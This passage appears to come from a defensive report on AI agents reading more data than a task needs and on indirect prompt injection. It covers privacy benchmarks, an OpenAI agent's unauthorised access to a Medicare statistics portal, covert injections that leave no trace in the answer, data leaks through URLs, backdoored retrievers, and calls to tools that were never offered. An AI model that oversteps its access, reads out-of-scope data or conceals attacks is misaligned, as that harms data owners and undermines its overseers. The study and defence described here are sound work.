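The permission list had to be exact, though. When the researchers added unneeded tools to it, the agents used them, and unneeded calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools. A broad list would therefore be of limited help to the clerk, because one that allows "supplier contracts" would still allow Hallam's. And a program that knows exactly which calls a request needs could usually preload the results instead.

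For requests with no such list, Zhang and colleagues built SelfAudit, a prompt that tells the agent to plan its calls, point to the words in the request that justify each one, delete the unjustified calls and run the rest. They tested the parts separately on moderate and vague requests with four models. In the table below, exposure is the average number of categories of personal data, such as addresses or card numbers, that unneeded calls returned per request.

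| Version | Inflation | Share of needed tools called | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2.28 | 94% | 2.26 |
| Justify each call | 2.42 | 96% | 2.46 |
| Filter the calls | 1.74 | 91% | 1.43 |
| Justify, then filter | 1.68 | 89% | 1.29 |

Justification alone raised exposure by 9%. The agents could find a reason for most calls, and they went ahead once they had written one. When asked for "the latest" on a user's social media, one model justified fetching posts, messages, followers and account settings, and dropped only the analytics call. Filtering alone lowered exposure by 36%, and the full procedure lowered it by 43%. Inflation fell by 24% with just one sentence telling the agent to call only the tools that the user's exact words required.

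With the filter, the share of needed tools that the model called fell by five points. The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-v3, which had called too few tools to begin with, called 24% more under SelfAudit. Because the filter is still the model's own judgement applied a second time, an operator who must rule out certain data can't rely on it.

### When the user would have wanted more

*OverAct* counts some calls as excess that a user may want. If the clerk asked only when the Halden contract renews, a good assistant would probably also look up the notice period, since the renewal date is little help if the deadline to cancel has already passed. On a literal reading of the request, the notice period lookup is over-retrieval.

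Zhang and colleagues tested this objection on 100 requests where an agent had made at least one unneeded call. They asked annotators whether, as the user, they would have wanted each of the 340 extra actions.

| Annotators' rating | Precise requests (30 extra calls) | Moderate requests (105) | Vague requests (205) | All requests (340) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 0.0% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
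| Neutral | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.5% | 17.0% |
| Unwanted | 93.3% | 79.0% | 63.9% | 71.2% |

So the objection holds for about one extra call in eight. As expected, it is strongest on vague requests, but even there the annotators rejected about four calls for each one they wanted. The annotators were only imagining themselves as users, with no real task to finish, which may have made extra help seem less valuable than it would to a user in a hurry. They also had no records of their own at stake.

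The ratings support a narrow default that an operator can widen for particular tasks. A purchasing department could decide once that every renewal question includes the notice period. The extra lookup would then be part of the task for every user, and the model would not have to infer whether to make it.

### Data that never appears in the answer

*OverAct* counts tools, so it can't show whether an agent requested too much data from one tool. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), from a different research group, examines the data that the tools returned. It tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks in 16 domains, with invented records and working tools. No task involved a malicious user or a planted instruction, and each could be completed in at least one way without accessing the sensitive data.

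The tasks test seven ways an agent might read more than it should. It might open an unrelated file with an ordinary name, or one whose name suggests it contains passwords. It might read a spreadsheet when the user named a shorter report, load years of history for a question about today, or request every field of a record when it needs only two. The other two cases involve a source with a confidentiality warning, and details that support a sensitive inference, such as purchases that suggest a customer is pregnant.

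Before running any agent, the researchers set the minimum scope of each task by asking, for every item, whether the task would fail without it. Information that would only confirm an answer was out of scope, so an agent that double-checked its answer in a sensitive file broke this strict rule. They counted a case as out-of-scope acquisition when a tool result contained an item from the prepared list of sensitive data. After the task, they switched off the tools and asked the agent a question designed to draw out a sensitive fact.

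| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Out-of-scope data acquired | Sensitive fact disclosed when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | 16.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 19.37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 28.51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | 29.61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 46.62% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.95% | 21.07% | 33.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 51.86% |
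| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | 37.48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 25.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | 57.53% |

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more out-of-scope data. The rank correlation was 0.818, where 1 means both measures rank the agents in the same order. The table only weakly supports the conclusion that over-retrieval comes with capability, because much of the correlation comes from the smallest models, which did less of everything. Among the six agents that completed the most tasks, the correlation is about 0.14. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost the same share of tasks, yet Claude Sonnet 4 acquired out-of-scope data two and a half times as often. A capable agent can evidently read less, although none of these models is among the strongest available now.

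An auditor who checks only an agent's answers would miss many cases where it reads more than it needs. In one hospital case, the user wanted a patient's fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The agent could have requested just those two values, but it requested the whole record, including the patient's national identity number and home address. Its answer gave only the two values, so a check of the answer would have found nothing wrong. The agent then revealed the identity number in response to a follow-up question.

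Zhang and colleagues' breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4 implies that in about 64% of the cases where the agent acquired out-of-scope data, its answer disclosed none of the listed sensitive facts. The data had still entered the context, where it can influence later steps, and an instruction planted in another document could direct the model to send it elsewhere. With a hosted model, the provider has also received the data.

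The follow-up question can't replace an inspection of the trajectory either, so an audit of retrieval has to examine the tool calls and their results. In 13% of cases on average, an agent disclosed a sensitive fact without any record of it acquiring out-of-scope information, perhaps by guessing the fact or inferring it from permitted data.

*PrivacyPeek* mostly measures over-retrieval, since the agents' credentials covered everything they opened. But in 163 of its cases, a source had a warning against access in its name and description before the agent opened it. If such a warning expresses the owner's wishes, opening the source is unauthorised retrieval. The acquisition rates in the table therefore combine two kinds of failure that an operator would want to treat differently.

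Warnings inside the data were unreliable too. In 44 cases the sensitive text carried a confidentiality notice, and seven of the ten agents acquired or disclosed more in those cases than in the rest. The two groups of cases differed in other ways, so the notices may not have caused the increase, but they didn't prevent acquisition.

Privacy instructions only partly reduced out-of-scope acquisition. Zhang and colleagues told five agents to act as privacy-aware assistants, listed the protected kinds of data and told them to refuse to confirm such records about a named person. The rate fell from 20.56% to 11.77% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.22% to 36.47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stayed above half its original level in all five agents. The researchers recommend that the person responsible for a workflow set its minimum scope with someone who knows the data, without input from the agent. For supplier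 questions, that could mean limiting each run to documents filed under one supplier number.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Neither benchmark includes a data owner who refuses the agent access. Such a refusal occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement, the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI said its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

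The access took place on 18 June, US time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents the government released on 23 November, puts it at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company reviewed earlier runs, and during that review its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next day, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

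Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, and acknowledged that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to".

Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported any evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle personal claims, according to Australian officials in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Accounts of what else the agent reached have changed. The table draws on the released documents, statements in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and IT-Online's report of the apology.

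| Date | Account | What the agent reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI's email to Services Australia | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files; it also wrote a test file. No evidence of access to credentials |
| 18 September | Briefing for the responsible minister | No evidence of access to personal information, credentials or data |
| 24 September | OpenAI's statement to the press | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names |
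| 24 September | Albanese | Public and non-public files |
| 28 September | OpenAI's apology | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; it also ran commands and wrote files |

The most serious discrepancy concerns the credentials, because a password or key may open other systems. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence the model had accessed any, and the minister said the same in a briefing eight days later. The apology then listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network.

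Accounts of what happened at other government sites also conflict. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agents' dealings with three of them "entirely normal" and said that only public information was involved. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool had returned application settings and operational logs. At the Victorian health department, agents had retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey results, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible. That depends on the department's own access policies, so it is uncertain where the owner boundary lies in that case.

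The government and OpenAI have also disagreed about the delay, though less over time. Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach. OpenAI at first attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The evidence came from OpenAI's records of its agents' runs, and the owner of the data had noticed nothing for almost three months.

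In late September, it was still unclear whether anyone had broken the law. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), the government intended to pursue criminal charges if it could, but had not yet established who was legally responsible.

One incident can't establish how often agents do this. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Those figures suggest a low rate per run, but the review may have missed other incidents. The case does show why measures against over-retrieval are insufficient. The agent was looking for spending statistics and took aggregate statistics among other things, so a filter that checked only whether each call served the user's request could well have approved the attempt. The retrieval was wrong because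 the owner had refused it, and the harness would have had to treat that refusal as final whatever the task required.

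## How retrieved text can redirect the model

The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal was still working on its operator's question. With indirect prompt injection, an outsider can change the model's task through retrieved text. The model receives that text in the same sequence as the clerk's question. Developers train models to treat retrieved text as information, and only this training stops a model from obeying an instruction in a web page.

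### The injection surface of the contract question

The injection surface is every place where someone other than the user or the operator can put text that the model will read. Answering the clerk's question about Halden Packaging took only five calls, but the injection surface still included several such places.

| Part of the surface | In the clerk's run | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | The web results in call 4 and the file excerpts in call 1 | Anyone with a page that ranks for the query, or who can post on such a page, such as a company with an entry in a trade directory |
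| Page bodies | The terms page in call 5 | Halden's web staff and contractors, and anyone who breaks into the site; on other sites, also commenters and advertisers |
| Shared files | The agreement, the amendment and the email with a price list | Every employee who can save to the drive, and outsiders whose attachments employees save there |
| Tool descriptions | The text that the harness sends with the clerk's question | The company's own developers or, for a bought-in tool, its supplier, who may be able to change the text later |
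| The retriever | The program that ranks files or pages | Whoever trained or supplied it; it adds no text but selects what the model reads |

The model reads a search result's snippet before choosing whether to open the page, so text in the snippet can affect it even if it leaves the page unopened. Shared files can also redirect the model, even though they look safer than the web. Halden wrote the price list and part of the contract, and would gain if the clerk missed the deadline for leaving the contract.

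Tests often leave out the last two rows. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) makes the standard assumption that an attacker controls only what tools return, not the tools' descriptions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, treats the documents, the retriever and the generating model as separate targets, so vetting every document protects only one of the three.

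### From one planted page to the next

With a single fixed retrieval, a planted passage can spoil the answer, but it can't affect which other passages the model receives, because the program has already selected them. A search agent works differently, as Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, set out formally. In slightly simplified form, the query and the documents in round t are

qₜ = π(Q, hₜ₋₁) and Dₜ = R(Q, qₜ),

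where Q is the user's question, π is the agent, R is the retriever and hₜ₋₁ is the record of everything so far. That record includes the documents from the first round, D₁. They therefore influence the second query, which determines D₂, and so on until the agent stops. The decision to stop depends on the same record.

Suppose an attacker edits Halden's entry in a trade directory so that it lists a new web address for the company's standard terms. The assistant reads the entry in call 4 and fetches the page at that address in call 5. That page would never have appeared in the results for anything the clerk might ask, and it might not even be in a search engine's index. The attacker needed only one page in the results to get the assistant to fetch a second, which could lead it to a third.

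Neither page has to contain anything that looks like a command. Honest websites also announce that their terms have moved, and an assistant that ignored every such notice would be bad at research. The loop still offers some protection, because another search might find Halden's genuine terms and reveal the contradiction.

### How exposure grows with reading

Suppose that a share p of the pages an agent might retrieve contains planted text, and that the agent reads n of them at random. Each page is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

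P(at least one planted page) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pages read | p = 0.1% | p = 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 58.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 98.8% |

The 0.1% is illustrative. The 4.3% was measured in *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked search results came from content farms or similar low-credibility sites. Few of those pages are likely to carry planted instructions, so the right-hand column shows how soon an agent meets an unreliable page, not how soon it meets an attack.

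A model follows planted instructions only some of the time. If each page has a probability p of containing them, and the model follows them with probability s, the chance that it is redirected at least once in n pages is 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and s at 5%, an agent that reads 100 pages has a 0.5% chance of being redirected.

The formula assumes that planted pages are scattered at random, but attackers have no reason to scatter them that way. Tran and colleagues describe poisoned passages with one part written to match a chosen question and another to steer the answer. Suppose a company's staff ask 1,000 questions and the assistant reads five pages for each. If five of the 5,000 pages contain planted text, p is 0.1%, and the formula gives every question a 0.5% chance of exposure. An attacker would instead aim one page at each of the five most valuable questions. The average is still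 0.5%, but exposure is 100% for those five questions and zero for the other 995.

Other dependencies between reads can raise or lower the chance of reading a planted page. If a planted page links to another, the next page is more likely to be planted too. But repeated searches on one subject often return the same pages, so 100 reads may give far fewer than 100 separate chances of finding a planted one.

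### Read-only tools that send data out

A read-only tool changes nothing at its destination, but it still sends data out in each request. A search query goes to the search company, and a web address goes to the server that holds the page. The part of the address after the domain name can contain almost any text. If planted text gets the model to fetch an address that includes Halden's prices, the server's owner has the prices as soon as the request arrives, even though the assistant has sent no email and changed no file.

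In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent runs a web search containing the attacker's target text, just as if it had sent an email or deleted a file. Anthropic points out that browser agents have more ways to send data because they can also fill in forms and click buttons.

This kind of leak requires private data in the context, text from an outsider and a request that leaves the company. In the clerk's run, the contract entered the context in call 2, the outsiders' snippets arrived in call 4, and call 5 contacted an outside server. Any unneeded file the assistant has opened, such as the Hallam Plastics contract, could also be sent.

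Data can also leak without an attacker. A search for "Halden Packaging terminate contract 90 days" gives the search company information that the clerk might not want Halden to know.

Real products have leaked data through injections. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could send data out without any action by the user. One system design defence is to restrict the addresses a tool may contact, which closes many routes but not all. VentureBeat describes a file planted in a shared folder that got data out through a permitted domain.

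### One bad page among the search results

Dong and colleagues built SafeSearch to test what happens when an ordinary question brings up one unreliable page. The test has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: planted instructions, harmful advice, misinformation, biased content and hidden advertising. In each case, the researchers added one generated web page to the genuine results of the agent's first search. They ran every case three times on 17 models and used a language model to judge whether the final answer showed the intended harm. This judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time.

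The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. SafeSearch uses the term for all five risks, although a misleading page may not come from an attacker. The highest rate, 90.5%, was for GPT-4.1-mini when a fixed program searched for the user's exact question. The same model had lower rates in the two harnesses that let it run its own searches.

| How GPT-4.1-mini searched | Planted instructions | Misinformation | All five risks |
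|---|---|---|---|
| A program searched once for the user's question | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| The model called a search tool up to three times | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| A deep-research harness split the question and searched in rounds | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool had the lowest overall rate, at 4.6%. GPT-5 with the same tool followed none of the planted instructions but was still vulnerable to other risks. Misinformation was the hardest to resist, presumably because a false statement, unlike an instruction to the model, doesn't look out of place on a web page.

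On these figures, preloaded retrieval is the most dangerous arrangement, which seems to contradict the argument that loops add risk. Part of the explanation is that additional searches dilute the influence of a bad page. Allowing GPT-4.1-mini nine searches instead of three made no difference, because it often stopped early. When the researchers forced it to use all its searches, the rate fell from 49.9% with three to 36.7% with nine.

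SafeSearch's design also favours the search loop, because only the first search could return a planted page and everything the agent found afterwards was genuine. If an attacker led the agent to a second planted page, the cross-check would confirm the first, and SafeSearch can't measure that. More reading therefore increases the chance of meeting a bad page but reduces its influence, provided that the other pages are independent of it.

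The absolute rates also need careful interpretation, because the researchers kept only cases where the planted page had worked on a baseline model, Qwen3-8B, and ran the tests in late 2025 on models that developers have since replaced. They describe the results as susceptibility in a simulation, not an estimate of how often agents fail in use. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites barely helped. Users would have had little reason to suspect the answers based on a planted page, because with a search tool these scored slightly higher for apparent helpfulness than normal answers (92.2 against 91.4 out of 100).

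### Early and late in a run

The damage a planted result does may depend on when it appears in a run. Rashidi tested this with 20 office tasks, each planned as a sequence of three tool calls. The attack was in the result of one of the first five calls, and the agent could take five turns. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate fell from 60% at the first position to zero at the fourth and fifth. The last column below gives the rate for only the runs that reached the planted result.

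| Position of the planted result | Followed | Read but not followed | Never read | Followed, among runs that read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

Most of the decline came from runs that ended before the agent reached the attack. Among runs that reached it, the rates at the first and second positions were close, and the later rows contain too few runs to establish a trend. With 20 runs per position, even the headline figure of 60% has a 95% interval from 39% to 78%.

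Changing the turn limit had almost no effect. At the first position, attacks succeeded in 60% of runs with limits of three and five turns and in 65% with a limit of seven, a difference of one run. At the second and third positions, the limit made no difference. Rashidi concludes that the turn limit is not a security control in this setting. This is because most runs finished the task within three calls, so a higher limit gave the agent nothing more to read. The conclusion doesn't apply to a research agent that would use every turn it had.

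The study also recommends cleaning the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred. This would do little to protect the clerk's assistant, because its first call searched the company's own drive and it received no web text until the fourth call.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted instructions at any position, but in nine of the 20 runs with the attack at the first position, it called no tools and so never retrieved the attack. The study consists of 460 runs on two small models. Across different wordings of the attack, success ranged from 25% for a plain request to 75% for one that assigned the agent a new role, but no difference was statistically significant.

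### Attacks that leave no trace in the answer

An attack success rate doesn't show whether the user could have noticed the attack. Lee and colleagues divided successful injections into overt ones, which the agent's final answer mentions, and covert ones, which it doesn't. They ran 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated banking, workplace chat, travel and office tools.

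An initial analysis covered 2,087 successful attacks of existing kinds. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent stopped working after the attacker's task and wrote its answer. In 68% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task before answering. The final answer tends to cover whatever the agent did last, so an agent that returns to the user's task and finishes it usually reports only that task.

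The researchers then wrote an attack that steers the agent back to the user's request afterwards. For each attack, both columns in the table give percentages of all 949 pairings, with no defence in place. The earlier attack in the table is the one that had stayed hidden most often.

| Model | Earlier attack succeeded | Earlier attack stayed hidden | New attack succeeded | New attack stayed hidden |
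|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Between 47% and 80% of the new attack's successes stayed hidden. Another existing attack succeeded on Llama-3.3-70B about as often as the new one (32.1% of pairings) but stayed hidden in only 2.6%. A defence that checked whether each call served the user's task lowered the new attack's success rate to between 4% and 20%, though most of the remaining successes stayed hidden.

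GPT-4o judged which answers mentioned the attack, and human reviewers checked only some of its judgements. The tests also ended after one answer, but a real user might discover the damage later. The four models are well behind the current frontier, so their rates are weak evidence about today's best agents. The mechanism would still apply to any assistant that reports only its final answer. For example, the clerk could receive the correct notice period from a run that also sent the contract to a stranger, and the leak would be visible only in the trajectory.

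### Malicious retrievers

Xu and colleagues studied an attacker who can't alter any document but can publish a retriever for others to use. Companies often download a retriever to index their own files because training one is expensive. The attacker's retriever behaves normally unless a question contains a trigger, which can be an everyday word such as "author". The team trained two retrievers this way and tested them on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

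One version of the attack pushed useful passages down the ranking. Without the trigger, answer quality changed by less than two points on F1, a 100-point measure of word overlap with the reference answer, so a routine quality test would probably have missed the attack. With the trigger, F1 fell by 19 to 31 points. In a separate test with 90 unaltered questions that contained "author", F1 fell by 14 to 35 points compared with the original retrievers, so an attacker doesn't need to influence what users type.

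Another version promoted a single existing document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question was about. Although the agent rewrote its query in each round, the article was among the top three results in every round for 99.8–100% of the questions. The agent searched for about one round longer than usual and still gave worse answers. A third version was designed to prolong the search. At its strongest setting, it increased the number of rounds by 78–88%, so it raises the cost of running the agent as well as reducing its accuracy.

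A retriever like this could rank Halden's 2023 agreement above the amendment whenever a question contained the word "notice". The clerk would get the old deadline, and scanning the files for planted instructions would find nothing, because every document the model read would be genuine. The contract register in the hybrid arrangement would prevent this particular error, since it loads the amendment without ranking. A `grep` search has no trained retriever to corrupt.

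The system that Xu and colleagues tested made the attack easier. Its retriever received the user's original question along with each new query, so the trigger was present in every round. In a system that sends only the model's own query, the attack would work only if the trigger remained after the model reworded the question. The researchers tried to repair the retrievers with further training on clean data, but triggered questions still scored 23 to 30 points below clean ones.

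### Developers' figures for frontier models

The strongest current models resist planted instructions far better than most of those in the studies above. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the test's comparison with other models. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of the tracker's results.

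| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts | Published in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Opus 5 system card |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Opus 5 system card |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Opus 5 system card |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Opus 5 system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Opus 5 system card |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Opus 5 system card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
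| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

The two sets may not use identical attacks, so the gap between 2.0% and 2.3% is not meaningful. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for differences in the attacks to explain. An operator who chooses an open-weight model for its price or privacy may be accepting a much higher risk of injection.

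According to Cross, OpenAI's newest results, reported on 7 October, put GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct attempts to override its instructions. The first figure implies a failure rate of 2.87%, but readers can't compare that with the table without knowing which attacks OpenAI used and how many attempts it allowed.

Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

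### Repeated attempts and adaptive attackers

A published success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The table compares this prediction with published results for three models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures, which are for a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, come from VentureBeat. The GPT-5.6 figures come from Schneier on Security.

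| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Repeated attempts raised every success rate several times over, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because the test scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker soon succeeds in the weak ones but keeps failing in some of the others, however many times they try. A persistent attacker's success rate therefore lies between the single-attempt rate and the formula's prediction. It also depends on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed.

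Developers also use different denominators when they calculate attack success rates. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. In a hypothetical test with ten environments, 14 successes in 1,000 attempts would give the same rate whether they all occurred in one environment or were spread across all ten.

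An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method that teaches agents to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. This stress test used only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected model.

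The same research casts doubt on claims that an agent has withstood thousands of attacks. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and another found 4,282. After retraining on the larger collection, the model still fell to new attacks on as many as 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 after retraining on the smaller one. Retraining on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four setups tested. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

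Fixed tests also go out of date. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (July 2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained a model to invent new attacks. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a coding agent with a 0.00% attack success rate in a test its developer had commissioned. One researcher's targeted attacks later succeeded in roughly 60–80% of attempts, on a small sample.

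An attacker who plants one page on the open web gets an attempt at every agent that visits it, so they don't need repeated attempts at the same agent. If the page redirects 0.2% of the runs that read it, 10,000 runs produce about 20 successes. The attacker also learns which wording worked from any request that carries data to their server.

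## Enforcing limits on retrieval

The strongest models rarely follow planted instructions, but an attacker whose page reaches thousands of runs needs to succeed in only one. Operators therefore need limits that hold even when the model makes a mistake. They can set these limits at enforcement points, where ordinary code can refuse an operation regardless of what the model has written. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for such a check at every tool call, including read-only calls, instead of one broad permission at the start of a run.

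In the clerk's assistant, a request for information passes five such points.

| Enforcement point | What the code decides | In the contract example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tool descriptions the model receives | The assistant has no email tool |
| Accepted calls | Whether to run this call with these arguments | It may read files under Halden's supplier number |
| Credentials | Whose rights the back end checks | The drive checks the clerk's rights |
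| Returned fields | Which parts of the data enter the context | Dates and notice periods, but no bank details |
| Onward flow | Where the data may go next | Contract text stays out of web searches |

Permission for one step doesn't carry over to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

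An instruction such as "open only Halden's files" is text in the model's context. It affects which tokens the model is likely to produce next, but so do the clerk's question and any text an attacker has planted. If the model writes a forbidden call, the instruction can't stop the harness from running it.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an instruction to the agent protects the data behind a tool from a user who tries to copy it. The attack, ToolSiphon, asks the agent ordinary-looking questions and uses names and details from each answer in later questions. Each data source held 200 records, and the attacker could ask 200 questions. Without a defence, the attack recovered 82% of a set of health records, 59% of a set of marketing emails and 74% of a set of legal texts. Telling the agent to reject attempts at extraction lowered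 these figures to 58%, 42% and 63%.

That instruction was the most effective of the general defences tested. A filter that blocked words such as "copy" and "repeat" lowered recovery of the health records only to 77%. Each question looked legitimate by itself, and the purpose was apparent only from the whole series.

Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of bad calls that reach the checks, so fewer calls are wasted on refusals. But an operator should expect any instruction to fail sometimes, and should rely on instructions alone only where a failure would be tolerable.

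### Tools the model can see and calls the harness accepts

Leaving a tool out is the easiest limit to apply. A model that never receives a tool's name is unlikely to call it, and exact permission lists nearly eliminated excess calls in *OverAct*. But the assistant then can't adapt. Without a web tool, it can't look up Halden's published terms even when the agreement refers to them.

Removing a tool's description from the context doesn't remove the function from the program. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) reports an example from Solveit, a coding environment where any Python function can become a tool. Claude 4.5 called `add_msg`, which Czapla had not offered it. The function existed, so the call worked and added a new note.

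Czapla then reproduced the problem deliberately. He offered Claude Opus 4.6 a single tool, `read_url`, and left another function, `read_secret`, in the same program. He also switched off a check in his client library that would have stopped `read_secret` from running. According to the system prompt, tools the user imported would become available. In his first message, he included an import line and told the model it could use `read_secret`. When he asked the model to run it, the model wrote the call, Anthropic's interface passed the call on and the function ran.

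This test was contrived, because the user himself asked for the forbidden call. Czapla says that models refuse such requests virtually every time. The model refused when he added an exclamation mark to his message, and made the call again when he changed the name of the imported module. An operator who tried a few wordings could easily conclude that the problem didn't exist. In a more realistic case, Czapla connected Claude Sonnet to the code-hosting site GitHub and gave it only the function for listing issues. The model called a different function, which returned his email address.

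The harness can fix this by comparing the name in each call with the list it sent for that run and refusing any call whose name isn't on it. This blocks no legitimate calls as long as the list is current. A model provider can also use structured decoding, which restricts generation so that only listed names can appear. When Czapla tried Anthropic's version in February 2026, it accepted at most 20 tools in strict mode. A set of 15 took a minute to compile and doubled response times. OpenAI's models usually run with structured decoding, but the forbidden request then tended to appear inside a permitted one, as in `read_url('read_secret("2026")')`.

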